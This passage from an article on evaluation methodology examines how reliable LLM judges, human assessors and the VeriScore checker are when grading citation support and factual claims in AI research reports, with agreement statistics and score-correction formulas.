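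Some of the difference came from human mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 disagreements, including some from a second part of the study. For sentences that assessors had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. In one case, an assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both their ages. In another, an assessor found full support for a sentence about Harry Styles in a passage that doesn't mention him, perhaps because the assessor already knew the story. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing and overlooking details at the end of a sentence.

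This is good evidence that the assessors were sometimes careless, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right. The sample contained only disagreements, and one person reviewed them. That person also chose "full support" for half the cases, whereas GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half.

A second language model is not an independent check on the first. On the disagreements from the first part of the study, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the overall scores from different LLM judges correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, but each judge agreed with the experts on only 51% to 57% of comparisons. A majority vote among models that share a systematic error will repeat that error.

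TREC's assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first passage each sentence cited. A sentence would fail if only the second passage supported it, which is a serious limitation for reports that combine sources.

### A checker that rejects too much

VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results, makes the opposite error. In their reproduction study, Amatya and colleagues audited it on 300 claims. Two of the researchers labelled the claims separately, using only the search results and without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. If the results couldn't settle a claim, the analysis counted it as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

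| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and the first annotator | 261 | 79.7% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and the second annotator | 289 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84.2% | 0.65 |

The first two rows suggest that VeriScore is about as good as a second human annotator. The last row makes it look better than a human, but that comparison is less fair because it leaves out the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are presumably the hardest.

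The kappa formula can be rearranged to find the chance agreement behind the consensus figure:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.84 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.54

Two judges who guessed in the same proportions would agree on about 54% of the claims. VeriScore's 84% agreement is 30 points higher, out of a possible 46.

The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These percentages imply about 32 errors on the 203 consensus claims, about 28 of which were rejections of supported claims. The search results contained the evidence for those claims, so the errors came from how VeriScore interpreted the results. This count excludes any true claims that VeriScore rejected because evidence was hard to find online, since the annotators couldn't confirm them either.

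The citation judges and VeriScore have different tasks, so they can err in opposite directions without contradiction, but this makes it risky to compare their scores directly. If a report has a citation recall of 80% and a VeriScore precision of 60%, some of the gap may come from the citation judge being lenient and VeriScore being strict.

### When the experts are wrong

Agreement with human judges is useful only if the judges are usually right. For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues tested experts' accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among the claims they had to check. The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, and each had published research on the topic. They wrote the questions for the agents and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. They knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

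The researchers created most of the hidden claims by introducing an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier, into sentences from real reports. The others were narrow claims that the researchers had checked against their sources. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly.

Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The experts must have accepted many of the planted errors, but the study doesn't report accuracy separately for true and false claims, so we can't tell how well they would do on an ordinary mixture. Of the other claims in the test set, 27% were unsupported. The next table shows what 60.8% could mean for a mixture like that, assuming natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones.

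| Accuracy on true claims | Implied accuracy on false claims | Implied accuracy on a mixture with 27% false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 90% | 55% | 81% |
| 60% | 61% | 60% |

The experts might therefore be right about nearly nine in ten ordinary claims. The conclusion that they missed about a quarter to a half of the planted errors is more robust, because it doesn't depend on their accuracy on the true claims.

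Huang and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-then-Score to improve the benchmark's labels. Every claim has a current label and a written reason for it. When a new automatic checker disagrees with a label, it has to submit its verdict and evidence. An auditor compares the two explanations and keeps the stronger one. The checker receives a score only after these updates, so it isn't penalised for correcting a mistake in the benchmark.

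The published result of 90.9% "over four rounds" covers one unaided round and three audits, each with a stronger checker:

| Round | Checker | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

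After the audit, the experts were right on 80.4% of the hidden claims, which was better than either they or the checker had managed alone. The checker was right on about 73%, according to a breakdown whose totals match round 1. The experts corrected 32 of their own mistakes, but they didn't simply copy the checker. Where it was wrong and they had been right, they kept the right answer on 19 claims and switched to the wrong one on only four. On another 16 claims, both were wrong at the start, and none of those errors was fixed, because the procedure can only find mistakes where the expert and the checker disagree.

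The experts also saw the same claims again in each round, and no comparison group rechecked them without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. The final figure has the same weakness as the first, because it mostly measures how well the experts rejected false claims. If they had become suspicious of every claim, they could have rejected all 120 false claims, wrongly rejected more than half of the 23 true ones, and still scored 90.9%.

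The audits took only about a third of the experts' total time. Huang and colleagues also simulated auditing a random half of the disagreements in each round, and accuracy reached 85.3% after three rounds. An evaluator with limited resources could therefore get much of the benefit.

In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators often deferred to the first when their specialisms differed even slightly. Adding a second expert can therefore raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

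### What the human judges see

Agreement figures depend heavily on what people have to do, and whether they see the automatic verdict first.

| Task | Source | Agreement with the automatic verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better report | Hwang and colleagues | 51.6% |
| Label the support for a sentence from scratch | Thakur and colleagues | 56% |
| Label the support after seeing GPT-4o's label | Thakur and colleagues | 72% |
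| Say whether a judge's score is reasonable | *A Tale of Two Graphs* | 97.5% |

The second and third rows come from the same study. Seeing GPT-4o's label might have helped the assessors notice details they would have missed, or it might have led them to accept the model's mistakes. The two groups of sentences were also about different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

The 97.5% in the last row is much weaker evidence than it looks. Five annotators read ten reports with a judge's scores and explanations for 254 criteria, and marked each score as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They approved 1,238 of the 1,270 scores they were shown. But two people can both call a 7 reasonable even if one would have given a 5 and the other a 9. The test also included no deliberately wrong scores, so there is no way to tell whether the annotators checked each score carefully or clicked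 "reasonable" out of habit.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* also reports strong agreement among the annotators, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. AC1 is an alternative to kappa that assumes little chance agreement when nearly all the labels are the same, whereas kappa assumes a lot. The annotators made 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria. Because they almost never objected to the same score, a version of kappa for several annotators would be close to 0. Both statistics are valid, but AC1 mainly reflects how rarely anyone objected. If the objections had identified real errors, more than one annotator should usually have noticed them.

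People can also change their minds when they see a judge's reasoning. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases in which the judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. The experts stood by their own answer in only about 16% of cases, and in the rest they switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective.

The first audit in *DeepFact* suggests that showing people a verdict can be useful if they already have their own answer and must weigh the evidence. A sensible procedure would be to collect independent labels first, then reveal the judge's reasons and record every change to the labels. Including some claims already known to be true or false would show whether the changes made the labels more accurate.

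### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can adjust its overall score. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If π is the true share of supported claims, the judge will accept a share

a = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

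Solving for π gives

π = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the claims in a report, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. Then

π = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

In a report with 400 claims, about 291 would be supported, and the judge would accept 276 of them. It would also accept 44 of the 109 unsupported claims, for a total of 320. The correction gives a rough count of the accepted claims that are unsupported, but it doesn't identify them.

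The published TREC totals and agreement rates imply that GPT-4o correctly identified about 93% of the sentences that assessors considered at least partly supported, but only 40% of those they considered unsupported. It accepted 82% of all the sentences, and correcting for these error rates brings that down to the assessors' figure of 65%. If only full support counts, both rates are about 74%. Error rates therefore apply only to the definition of support used to measure them.

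The same errors also make agents look more alike. If the first judge accepts 80% of one agent's claims and 75% of another's, the corrected figures are 73% and 64%, so a gap of 5 points becomes 9. This assumes the judge has the same error rates for both agents. If one agent's format or style causes the judge to make more errors, as may have happened with Elicit, the evaluator needs separate error rates for that agent.

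Evaluators have to estimate specificity from human labels, and a small audit may contain few unsupported claims. If the 0.60 came from only 20 unsupported claims, its margin of error would be about 21 points, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 55% to 80%. Checking extra claims that seem likely to be unsupported is worthwhile, as long as the evaluator weights the results to account for the oversampling.

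Evaluators can also work directly from how often people confirm each verdict. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and overturned 35% of its rejections. VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in each of the untrained model's biographies, or about 43%. (The model's published precision of 35% is lower because it averages the scores of individual biographies.) If the audit's rates apply to those biographies, the corrected figure is

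0.43 × 0.97 + 0.57 × 0.35 = 0.62

This estimate is rough, because the rates come from several models and exclude claims the annotators disagreed on. But a difference of about 19 points is far larger than most of the gaps between models in that study.

Both corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the assessors overlooked evidence in the passages, as some did at TREC, the corrected score will reflect their mistakes.
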